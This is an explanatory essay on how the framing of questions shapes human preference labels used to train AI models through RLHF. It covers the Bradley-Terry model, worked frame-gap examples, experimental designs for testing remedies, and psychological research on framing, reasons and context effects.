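# Elicitation designs that reduce preference-construction artifacts in alignment data

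## What does it mean that a preference is constructed while it is being asked for?

Companies train AI language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many such marks, called preference labels, then shape what the model writes. A preference-construction artifact is a systematic pattern in the labels caused by how the question was asked rather than by the responses.

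Such patterns arise because people often have no answer ready when asked, so they form one from whatever considerations are salient. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference, in contrast to one recalled from a stable ranking. A frame is any feature of the question that should not change the answer but may, such as its wording, its format, the order of the options, or the context. Researchers have proposed ways of asking questions and training models that should make the labels depend less on frames.

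### From a label to a trained model

In RLHF, annotators first compare pairs of responses. Engineers then train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses the annotators preferred. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In this last stage, the reward model stands in for the annotators, often on prompts they never saw.

The interface may record more than a bare choice. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale without a tie, which Anthropic used for its early Claude models, and a five-point scale with one. In practice, he notes, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The link between those labels and the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

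P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to A as an answer to x. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives A about 73%, and a two-point lead gives A about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible.

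For a single pair, if 75 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1.10. If another wording of the question had brought A only 60 votes, the difference would have been about 0.41. The formula has no term for the wording. Lambert makes the same point about the score as a whole, a single number that has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's culture, the interface and the influence of how the comparison was framed.

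### What the label is supposed to report

In *Position*, a paper on what annotation data contain, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the procedure: each annotator has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third assumption because disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, though they do not call them simply false. These assumptions are a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold settled views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions. The assumptions are less safe for judgments about political neutrality, emotional support or controversial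 advice.

A preference that exists beforehand should come out the same however one asks. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of two decades of experiments, divides this requirement in two. Description invariance means that equivalent wordings give the same answer. A shopper who wants the yoghurt marked "95% fat-free" should want it just as much when the label reads "5% fat". Procedure invariance means that equivalent formats give the same ranking, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale put two stones in the same order. Someone who would choose the flat by the lake over the flat in town should also be willing to pay more rent for it.

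Preferences often fail both tests. On wording, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reported that changes of perspective often reverse the relative desirability of options. People choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. In the best-known demonstration on format, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, including 87%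 of those who had chosen the safe bet.

The leading explanation is that a format draws attention to the features that resemble it. A price is an amount of money, so people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually too little. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the money prizes with non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether the reversals came from circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) or from answers that changed with the format, and found that only 10% were circular. In preference labeling, a check for cycles among one annotator's choices, all made in one format, would miss the other 90%.

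Answers can differ widely between question formats. In a problem about highway safety, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options construct their preferences rather than reading them off a "master list". Like the "adaptive decision maker" of Payne, Bettman and Johnson, they pick a strategy to suit the task, such as relying on the most important attribute, ignoring what the options have in common, or starting from one number and adjusting it. When the task changes, so does the strategy, and sometimes the preference. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) describes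 three ways that questions can distort the answers of people who do not know what they want. The questions can confuse them, which adds random error; hint at a "correct" response, which adds systematic error; or suggest a clarity of opinion that they do not have, which produces judgments that are too extreme.

The subjects of these experiments judged gambles and public programmes, not AI responses. The case for applying the results to AI responses depends on how similar the tasks are, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete texts is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question. They also have some direct evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings in which annotators often contradicted themselves on repeated and near-identical items.

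### The reply that preferences are there to be discovered

Many economists resisted this conclusion. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen criticisms of the gambling experiments and ran their own with better incentives and controls. They expected the reversals to disappear, but the reversals persisted. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but may fail to express them in an unfamiliar task. On this view, people's early, erratic answers are mistakes, and with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

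If Plott is right, practice should make unstable labels more stable, and experiments partly support him. Slovic himself reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In a laboratory experiment with 62 participants, *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* found that people's treatment of probabilities moved toward the rational benchmark when they saw the result of each choice immediately, but not when they repeated the choices without that feedback. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls a series of tests in which he and his colleagues found that violations of standard theory often persisted despite repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in markets. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*,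 call the evidence mixed.

Even on the favourable reading, annotation looks like a poor setting for discovering preferences. Annotators make many comparisons but seldom experience the results, because the advice in the responses goes to someone else and they move straight on to the next pair. These conditions are close to those in which repetition alone did not help.

Kahneman took a position between the two in a 2015 email exchange that Sugden reprints. He recalled asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket if they had lost the one they already had, and whether they would buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who saw the lost-ticket version first often switched from not buying to buying when they saw the cash version, while those who saw the cash version first stuck with buying. They seemed to regard one of their two answers as more truly their own. But when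 a problem described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost, people who saw that they had contradicted themselves were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that either frame was the better guide. Kahneman said these observations were informal. Still, they suggest that the dispute has no single answer for all questions, and that a better question may bring out the preference behind some contradictory labels when others may have no preference behind them.

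### Five reasons why labels vary

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job to care for an ageing parent. Response A sets out the financial and legal points. Response B is warm and recommends leaving the job. Annotators are asked which is more helpful, and they split 60 to 40.

Some of the 40 may have clicked the wrong button or skipped a line, which is random error. Some may have no view and answer because the task demands an answer. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, after 1964 work by Philip Converse, which found that people's answers on several political issues at one time were only weakly related to their answers at another. Others construct a preference from real considerations, but which ones they weigh depends on the moment. An annotator who has just checked five responses for factual errors may favour A, and might have favoured B after reading five messages from people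 in distress. Another group has read "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" while their colleagues read it as "informative", so the two groups have answered different questions. And some annotators have a lasting disagreement with the others, because they believe a good adviser takes a side on family duty and will still believe it next year.

The Bradley-Terry model turns the split into the same difference in scores in every case. To tell the causes apart one has to ask again, and the pure cases would look roughly like this:

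| Cause | Same person, same question later | Same person, different frame | Effect of adding annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Occasional changes in no particular direction | The same | Averages out |
| Non-attitude | Changes freely | May follow any cue, such as position on the screen | Share drifts toward an even split, or toward the cue |
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable while the same considerations are salient | Shifts with the frame | Shift remains |
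| Differing reading of the criterion | Stable | Stable, unless the new wording settles the meaning | Blends answers to different questions |
| Lasting disagreement | Stable | Stable | Shows more exactly how opinion divides |

Real answers mix these categories. Ghafouri and colleagues admit that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap considerably, and they separate the two by asking whether the content gives any plausible basis for a preference. They also warn that consistency checks cannot catch an annotator who interprets a criterion differently, because the annotator can misread it the same way every time.

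A constructed preference may still be worth having. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts arguably has a weak preference of measurable strength, which a model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when the contexts raise different legitimate considerations. They reject it for non-attitudes, where no preference lies behind the variation, and for variation that follows surface wording or presentation order, which no one wants a model to learn.

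### Why more labels do not solve the problem

Collecting more labels, the usual remedy for noisy data, reduces random error because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The typical error of an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. More labels don't reduce a shift that all annotators share, because there are no opposite errors to cancel it.

Suppose 50% of annotators would choose A under one wording and 58% under another. This difference of 8 percentage points, measured from each person's first answer, is the frame gap. A company that uses only the second wording will get 58%, give or take about 5 points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the frame gap. The company's reward model will score A about 0.32 higher than the alternative, where the first wording would have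 produced a tie. The company then trains the language model against that score, and Lambert warns that heavy optimisation amplifies such biases in the data.

More elaborate statistics offer limited help. Engineers can extend the Bradley-Terry model with separate terms for each annotator or item, but if everyone saw the same wording, the data can't separate its effect from the quality of the responses. Using both wordings reveals the gap but not which figure is right, and if the preference took shape during the question, there may be no neutral wording. A half-and-half mixture gives 54%, but that figure depends on someone's choice of mixture. If a remedy removes a framing effect from the labels but the effect returns through another choice of this kind, it is a relocated effect.

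Slovic cites a suggestion he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that designers of surveys that put a money value on the environment should act as architects building a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one, because the questions help to build the values. The proposals for preference data fall into four groups. The first has annotators give reasons or discuss a case before they judge it, although experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, cast doubt on how much stated reasons reveal. The second asks people the same question more than once in different formats, such as ratings and rankings, and uses the contradictions as information. The third replaces the reward model's single score with a distribution or some other measure of uncertainty. The fourth changes the training target so that it can leave a pair of responses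 unranked when annotators neither prefer one nor find them equally good.

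## How can one tell whether a remedy reduces a framing effect or only moves it?

Any of these remedies could make preference labels look better without making annotators less sensitive to the wording of the question. Suppose a company has its annotators write down a reason before they choose. To find out whether the wording now matters less, the company needs four figures for the same pair of responses: the share of annotators who choose B under each of two wordings, with the written reason and without it. It can get them by assigning annotators at random to four groups. If p is the share of a group that chooses B, the two frame gaps are:

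G(without) = p(no remedy, wording 1) − p(no remedy, wording 2)

G(with) = p(remedy, wording 1) − p(remedy, wording 2)

The remedy reduces the framing effect if G(with) is closer to zero than G(without). A remedy that changes the gap from +20 points to −20 reverses the effect without shrinking it.

Both the wording and the remedy have to be assigned at random. If annotators chose whether to write a reason, the careful ones might volunteer, and a smaller gap between wordings among them might reflect their care rather than the writing. A comparison with a gap measured last year has a similar weakness, because the annotators and prompts may differ.

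The test uses only each person's first answer to a pair, because someone who has already judged the pair under one wording may recognise it under the other and repeat their earlier choice to be consistent. When the remedy takes several steps, as a discussion does, the test uses the first answer each person gives afterwards, having seen only one wording.

### One hundred annotators and two questions

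Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B. B has an obvious strength and an obvious flaw, while A has neither. When asked which response to keep, the annotators look for strengths, and 65 keep B. When asked which to discard, they look for flaws, so 55 discard B and 45 keep it. The two questions pose the same choice, so the 20-point difference in how many keep B is the frame gap.

If nobody moves against the frame, 45 people favour B under either question, 35 favour A under either question, and 20 follow the frame. Without that assumption, the gap shows only the net movement. The totals would still be 65 and 45 if 30 people followed the frame and 10 moved against it. In the most extreme case with these totals, 55 follow the frame, 35 move against it, and only 10 have a steady view.

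A Bradley-Terry model trained on the "keep" labels gives B a lead of ln(65/35) = 0.62. Trained on the "discard" labels, it gives B a lead of ln(45/55) = −0.20, so A is slightly ahead. An even mix of the two sets of labels gives B a 55% share and a lead of 0.20. If a fraction w of the labels comes from the "keep" question, B's share is 0.45 + 0.20w, so B has the majority only when w is above 0.25.

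The example assumes we know how the same 100 people would answer each question. A real study can observe only one first answer per person, so it has to estimate the gap by comparing separate groups, which takes many people for a single pair of responses. With 50 annotators per question, an observed gap of 20 points has a margin of error of about 19 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a remedy has halved the gap, a study would need roughly 750 people in each of the four groups. Researchers can get more data from each annotator by having them judge many different pairs, each under one wording, but they then have to make sure that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If "keep" helps the longer response by 20 points in one pair and hurts it by 20 in another, the average gap is zero although the wording matters in both.

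### Why agreement, consistency and accuracy are not enough

Other measures are easier to collect than the frame gap. One is agreement, the chance that two annotators who got the same question chose the same response, averaged over the two questions. The table compares it with the frame gap, using hypothetical figures.

| Situation | Keep B, "keep" question | Keep B, "discard" question | Frame gap | Agreement |
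|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 52.5% |
| Guidelines that strengthen the pull of each question | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| Half the annotators answer at random | 57.5% | 47.5% | 10 points | 50.6% |
| A remedy that nearly removes the framing effect | 56% | 54% | 2 points | 50.5% |

Agreement is highest where the frame gap has doubled, because a strong frame pushes people in the same direction. It falls when the remedy works, because these annotators are divided over A and B. But the frame gap can shrink without anyone getting better at resisting the wording, as in the row with random answers, where carelessness halves it. A study therefore also needs some pairs in which one response is clearly better, and careful annotators should still pick that response almost every time.

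Within-person consistency can mislead too. In the original example, it is 80% if everyone treats the second question as new and nobody's answer shifts in the opposite direction to the overall framing effect. If the interface displays each person's earlier answer and everyone repeats it, consistency rises to 100%. But the people who saw the "keep" question first still favour B by 65 to 35, and those who saw "discard" first still favour A by 55 to 45. The psychologists LeBoeuf and Shafir found that consistency can rise while the framing effect persists in first answers.

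A reward model's accuracy is the share of new labels it predicts correctly. A model that scores B above A predicts 55% of the labels from an even mix of questions and 65% from the "keep" question alone. If the company dropped the "discard" question, accuracy on this pair would rise by 10 points, but its annotators would be just as sensitive to the wording. A model gains accuracy by learning the framing effect as long as the test labels come from the same question as the training labels.

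### When the effect moves

The even mix of questions is the simplest example of a remedy that only moves a framing effect. The annotators' answers still differ by 20 points between frames, but the winner now depends on the choice of w.

To tell whether a remedy has only moved a framing effect, researchers have to vary the choices the remedy introduces and see whether the final result changes. For instance, after a discussion, the members of a group might all give the same answer under either wording. But groups in which most people first saw the "keep" question might settle on B, and the other groups on A. The framing effect would then have moved, because the answer would depend on which question most of the group saw first. If the remedy is a training target that leaves some pairs unranked, researchers have to vary what the model does by default when it has no ranking to follow.

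A remedy that only moves a framing effect can still be an improvement. Engineers who choose a mix of questions know they have made a choice, and they can report how the result depends on it. A company that has used only one wording may not know that another would have produced a different winner.

### Choice with frames

Economists usually describe a person's choices with a function that assigns to each set of options the one the person picks. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a second input. Their extended choice function c depends on the set of options and on the frame f, which might be the order of names on a ballot, the default in an online shop or a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. If S is the set containing responses A and B, an annotator who follows the frame has

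c(S, keep) = B and c(S, discard) = A

while a steady supporter of B has c(S, f) = B for both values of f.

An observer who does not know the frame sees only which options a person picks in at least one frame. An annotator who follows the frame picks each option in some frame, which looks like indifference to this observer. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, without further assumptions, the observer cannot distinguish choices that depend on frames from choices that are indeterminate for any other reason. In one of their examples, a shopper gives each product a fixed weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product and buys the product with the highest result. With enough advertising any product can win, so a list of purchases that leaves out the advertisements carries no information about the weights. For the same reason, a company that wants to study framing should store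 the wording, order and format with every label. Salant and Rubinstein also define a ranking that holds across all frames, which is relevant to training targets that leave pairs unranked.

Their model applies only when the frame is irrelevant to the merits of the options. They give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. The best choice depends on the woman, but she is hardly a frame, because a different couple is a different outcome. "Keep" and "discard" could also differ in more than framing. If some annotators take "discard" to mean that no user should ever see the response, and "keep" to mean only that it is the better of two, they are answering a different question under each wording. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, points out that the wordings in framing experiments are sometimes not equivalent, in which case the results support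 no valid conclusion about framing or rationality. So before calling a gap an artifact, researchers should find out what annotators take each wording to mean.

### Can a framing effect be rational?

If the two wordings are equivalent and everyone knows it, standard decision theory treats a change of answer as a mistake, because the theory requires description invariance (philosophers call this the extensionality principle).

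Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, rejects this principle. He accepts that some frames merely prime a response, as when people avoid risk in a problem described in terms of gains but seek it when the same problem is described in terms of losses. But other frames draw attention to reasons. Shakespeare's Macbeth prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, though he knows that taking the throne is murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be appropriate. He sees milder versions in everyday life, when people reframe a temptation to resist it, come to see a game from the point of view of "we" instead of "I", or try to understand how an opponent describes a conflict.

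An annotator could face a small version of Macbeth's problem. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak first novel. Response A praises it, and response B calls it unpublishable. The annotator prefers an honest reply (B) to flattery (A), but also prefers kind praise (A) to a crushing verdict (B), while knowing that the honest reply and the crushing verdict are the same text.

Bermúdez's article drew 27 commentaries, to which he replied in *Frames and rationality* (2022). Lau raises the most useful objection for annotation in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*. He argues that preferences like Macbeth's hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Similarly, a person can have general preferences for honesty over flattery and kindness over cruelty, but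 should still reach a single verdict on a particular case. Lau also argues that if resisting temptation has value, that value was part of the outcome from the start, and the person had underestimated it.

Weisel and Zultan (2022) think Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes, which people can trade off in the ordinary way. They grant, however, that framing may change how someone perceives an aspect. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) challenges Bermúdez's claim that people's preferences are about outcomes under a description, on the grounds that the people in his examples know both descriptions fit one outcome. Crockett and Paul (2022) add that in self-serving choices, reasoning within a frame can be rational from the person's own point of view but irrational from an outsider's.

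Lau accepts one kind of rational framing effect. If a project will succeed only when people approach it with the right mindset, it makes sense to pursue it in that mindset and not in another. He keeps the principle by treating the project and the mindset together as what people choose. This exception matters little for annotation, because an annotator's mindset does not change the text of the response.

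If Lau is right, the two conflicting labels on the novel each reflect part of a judgment, and the gap should shrink when annotators see both descriptions before they answer. Researchers could test this with the four groups. If the gap remained, that would not prove Bermúdez right, because annotators might still be following the last cue they saw. His defence also requires a reason behind each answer, so it would not cover the contradictory answers about lives saved and lives lost that left Kahneman's respondents dumbfounded.

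### What the annotators are there to do

Whether a company should want the frame gap to disappear depends partly on why it asks annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can hold authority, as a representative group entitled to settle how the system behaves. The role affects how to interpret the 20 annotators who follow the frame.

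If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the standard is what the designers would have said. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work on InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to turn down prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Suppose such designers would keep B. The 20 annotators are then right only under the "keep" question. The designers can check both questions against their own labels and use the one that better matches their judgment, so a wording that pushes people toward B would be legitimate.

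Factual questions have a correct answer that the designers do not set. If the task is to find the response with the correct dose of a medicine, the answer is the same whether people are asked which response to keep or which to discard, so anyone who favours a different response under each question is wrong under one of them. Adding annotators may not help. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in favour of larger pools of annotators, implies that a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong. But if B has the correct dose, only 45% are right under the "discard" question, so a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

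When the data are meant to show a community's preferences, Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side, because the company wants to estimate how opinion is divided. If the whole community would respond to the wording as the annotators do, 65% and 45% are both accurate, each for its own question, and the average of 55% matches neither answer. The shift is an error only if the community has a settled view that one of the questions distorts.

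When annotators hold authority, a shift in their answers may be part of their decision. One of Coyne's sample questions for this role is whether the system "should not be able to produce this output". People can reasonably want stronger grounds for banning a response than for preferring another, so a change of answer between those two questions deserves respect. But the designers choose the question, and in the example they can make either response win by moving the share of "keep" labels across the 25% line. That would leave the annotators with authority in name only. Coyne considers independence from the designers a precondition of this role, and he warns against companies that advertise it while keeping control themselves.

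Annotators' roles also affect how to interpret agreement among them. Coyne considers agreement a sensible check when annotators extend the designers' judgment or report facts. It is inappropriate when they represent a population or hold authority, because then there is no reason to expect them to agree.

Many instructions don't specify the annotator's role. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that they could have applied company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. It could also produce a false frame gap. "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" assign different roles, so different answers to them are not evidence of a preference-construction artifact.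 Coyne thinks experiments are still needed to show how much instructions change the way annotators approach their task. Until then, a study of framing should state the annotators' role explicitly and keep it the same under both wordings.

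## Does thinking harder or giving reasons make people less sensitive to framing?

A company worried about careless labels can ask its annotators to slow down or to write a reason for each choice. This should reduce framing effects if frames mainly affect people who give a question little thought. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly on students and online workers who judged medical programmes, gambles and consumer goods. None of the experiments below involved annotators of AI responses. The results are mixed, and the broadest test found no benefit.

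Some psychologists compare frames to visual illusions, which persist no matter how closely people look. Others think that people who thought harder would notice other ways to describe the problem and so rely less on the description they were given. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested the second view in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*.

### Seven problems, with and without reasons

In LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study, 365 Princeton undergraduates answered up to seven problems, each in only one of two wordings. Half simply chose, while the other half were also told to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice". Everyone then filled in the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and the researchers split the students at the median score.

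The best-known problem concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the second wording, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, while the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same, but the wording changed many answers, as it did in four other problems that asked for a choice:

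| Problem | Option counted | First wording | Second wording | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Risky programme | 28% (lives saved) | 68% (lives lost) | 40 points |
| A sure $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | Gamble | 28% (gains) | 57% (losses) | 29 points |
| Cancer treatment | Radiation, not surgery | 27% (survival rates) | 51% (mortality rates) | 24 points |
| Theatre visit | Buying a ticket | 63% (lost a ticket) | 83% (lost cash) | 20 points |
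| Election | Voting for Carl | 39% (rival is the status quo) | 57% (Carl is the status quo) | 18 points |

The remaining two problems, about the fairness of a pay cut and of a tax allowance, also showed clear framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that the versions of the theatre and election problems differ slightly in more than their description.

If giving reasons or enjoying thinking protected people from framing, the wording would affect their answers less than other people's, a difference statisticians call an interaction. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested for 28 interactions, 21 of which involved the wording. Only one of the 28 was significant, about what chance would produce, and it was in the opposite direction. In the cancer problem, the wording had a strong effect on students who gave reasons but no reliable effect on those who only chose. Students' scores on the Need for Cognition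 scale had almost no correlation (0.02) with how often their answers followed the wording.

Each problem on its own was a weak test. The disease problem had 234 answers, or about 58 for each combination of wording and instruction. If giving reasons had cut the framing gap from 40 percentage points to 20, a sample of that size would have detected the change only about a third of the time. The evidence that giving reasons doesn't reduce framing effects therefore comes from all seven problems together. The instruction also required little of students, who could choose first and explain afterwards, but filling in a comment box on an annotation form requires about as much.

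LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite studies in which experts were as susceptible to framing as novices, and people with money at stake were as susceptible as people without. So hiring specialists or paying bonuses may not solve the problem.

### More consistent, but equally framed

In the second study, 292 students answered both versions of the disease and election problems. They spent about 50 minutes on other tasks between the two versions of the disease problem, and about 25 minutes between the two versions of the election problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir changed the names of the programmes and candidates to make the repetition less obvious.

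Students who enjoyed thinking, as measured by their Need for Cognition score, were more consistent. On the disease problem, 79% of them gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of the others. On the election problem, the figures were 68% and 56%. But the wording affected their first answers just as much as everyone else's. Among all students, 25% chose the risky programme if they first read about lives saved and 57% if they first read about lives lost. This 32-point gap did not depend on the Need for Cognition score, and neither did the 16-point gap on the election problem.

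LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that thoughtful people are more consistent because they more often recognise the second version of a question and repeat their first answer. When Levin and colleagues put a week between the two versions, people who enjoyed thinking were no longer more consistent than others. On this evidence, a company that kept only its most consistent annotators would retain more of the people who enjoy thinking, but the first labels would depend on the wording as much as before.

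### Experiments that found a reduction

Several other experiments did find that thought or reasons reduced framing effects, but they asked people to do quite different things.

Miller and Fagley asked people for reasons in almost the same way in 1991, and found that the wording affected choices only when they did not ask. LeBoeuf and Shafir think these data are largely inconclusive. Two of the problems showed a framing effect only when people were not asked for reasons, and one showed an effect only when they were. The rest showed no effect either way, so there was no effect for reasons to remove.

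Takemura reported in 1994 that the framing effect disappeared when people justified their choices. In his 1993 experiment, however, 54% of those who gave a justification chose the risky option under the gain wording and 81% under the loss wording, a gap of 27 points. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people chose the risky option under both wordings.

In a 1997 study, Sieck and Yates asked for much more effort. People wrote themselves a memo with the best arguments for the option they planned to choose, according to Sieck's *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*. The writers were less biased than the control groups and more confident that they had chosen well. But LeBoeuf and Shafir report that the bias fell only when people had to spend 50 minutes on a problem before choosing, and that the long delay may simply have distracted them from the original wording. Even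 then, an 18-point gap remained on the disease problem. The extra confidence could also cause problems in preference data. A company that gave more weight to labels from confident annotators would favour people who had written such memos, whether or not the wording still influenced them.

In the first study of *Decision framing* (Simon, Fagley and Halleran, 2004), which had 206 participants, asking for a reason did not change the framing effect. In the second, which had 257, some participants wrote out the options as they would describe them to a friend. The framing effect disappeared among those who did this and also scored high on the Need for Cognition scale. Rewriting may work better because it makes people produce a second description of the problem, whereas they can give a reason while relying on the original one. But if the groups were of similar size, only about 64 people both rewrote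 the options and scored high, so a modest framing effect among them could have gone undetected.

Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, gave 120 older and 120 younger adults a series of hypothetical gambles. To prompt calculation, they had some participants multiply sums of money by percentages after every four gambles, while the others recalled the gambles' starting sums. The framing effect was smaller among those who multiplied. In a second experiment, with 272 people, it was smaller among those told to "think like a scientist" than among those told to follow their gut reactions.

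Arithmetic can show that the gain and loss versions of these gambles are equivalent. A person who receives $150 and then a sure gain of $270 ends with $420, and so does a person who receives $450 and then a sure loss of $30. The risky options match in the same way. Each participant in these experiments also saw both versions, which gave them some chance to notice the parallel. An annotator who compares two replies to a grieving user has no such calculation to use.

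*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) cites another positive result, in which Almashat and colleagues reduced framing effects in medical decisions by having people list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The paper's own two experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, examined thinking style instead. None of the measures, which covered enjoyment of thinking, open-mindedness, confidence with numbers and the ability to override a wrong first intuition, predicted who would follow the frame.

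Some framing effects may also come from how people understand the words, which more thought would not necessarily change. The same article describes an experiment by Mandel in which the usual effect appeared among people who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, but not among people who took the numbers as exact. The two wordings describe different programmes to someone who reads the numbers as "at least", so that person can give a good reason for choosing differently.

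Reductions in framing effects come mostly from tasks in which people worked with the options before choosing, such as by recalculating them, rewriting them or listing points on both sides. The evidence is weaker for simply asking people to give a reason. This made no difference in the studies by LeBoeuf and Shafir and by Simon and colleagues, and the older results in its favour are hard to interpret.

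### When the context supplies the reason

Asking for reasons can also make choices depend more on context. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer pick the option with the best reason behind it. A comparison with a third option can provide that reason, even if nobody wants the third option.

Simonson's first example is the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option raises that option's share of choices. Students chose between a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and one for $2.80 rated 75. Some also saw a third beer for $3.10 rated 75, which is a worse buy than the $2.80 beer and so gives people a reason to pick that one. Others saw a third beer for $2.20 rated 65, which gives people a reason to pick the $1.90 beer instead. The $1.90 beer got 31% of choices when there was no third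 beer, 43% when the third beer was inferior to it, and 19% when the third beer was inferior to the $2.80 beer. Most models of choice rule out the rise from 31% to 43%, because they assume that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one.

The compromise effect is the tendency of an option to gain share when it becomes the middle one. Simonson asked students to choose between a flat 11 miles away in very good condition (rated 90) and one 6 miles away rated 75. When he also described a third flat, one mile away and rated 60, the 6-mile flat became the middle option and its share rose from 50% to 66%, even though the third flat was marked as unavailable.

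To test whether needing reasons strengthens these effects, Simonson randomly assigned 372 students to two groups. One group answered anonymously. The other put their names on their answers and were told that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justification. Among the anonymous students, 42% chose the $1.90 beer when it had the inferior neighbour and 26% when its rival did, a difference of 16 points. Among students who might have to justify their choices, the figures were 44% and 11%, a difference of 33 points. Across the two beers and two cars that Simonson tested, the difference was on average 17 points larger among the students who might have to justify their choices.

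His statistical model measures the effect on the same logarithmic scale as Bradley-Terry scores. An inferior neighbour added 1.17 to an option's score among anonymous students and 1.61 among those who expected to justify their choice. This multiplied the odds of choosing that option over a rival by about 3.2 in the first group and 5.0 in the second.

The evidence on compromise is weaker. In a pilot with 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly stronger among those who expected to justify their choices. In the main study, the effect was strong in both groups, and the average difference between them, 2.6 points, was not significant. The difference was significant at Simonson's own university. After seeing the results, he suggested that students at two of the three universities may not have taken the threat of evaluation seriously.

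He also had 21 graduate students think aloud as they chose. One had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, and initially chose the nearest shop. The student then noticed that the third shop was both closer and better stocked than the second, and switched to the third, although it was farther away than the original choice. Students also tended to talk more when they chose a compromise option. Of those transcripts, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% for other choices. These figures don't show that longer thought caused the effects, because hard decisions probably take more words and are also more easily swayed by context. But they suggest that a long explanation is poor evidence that an annotator has ignored the context.

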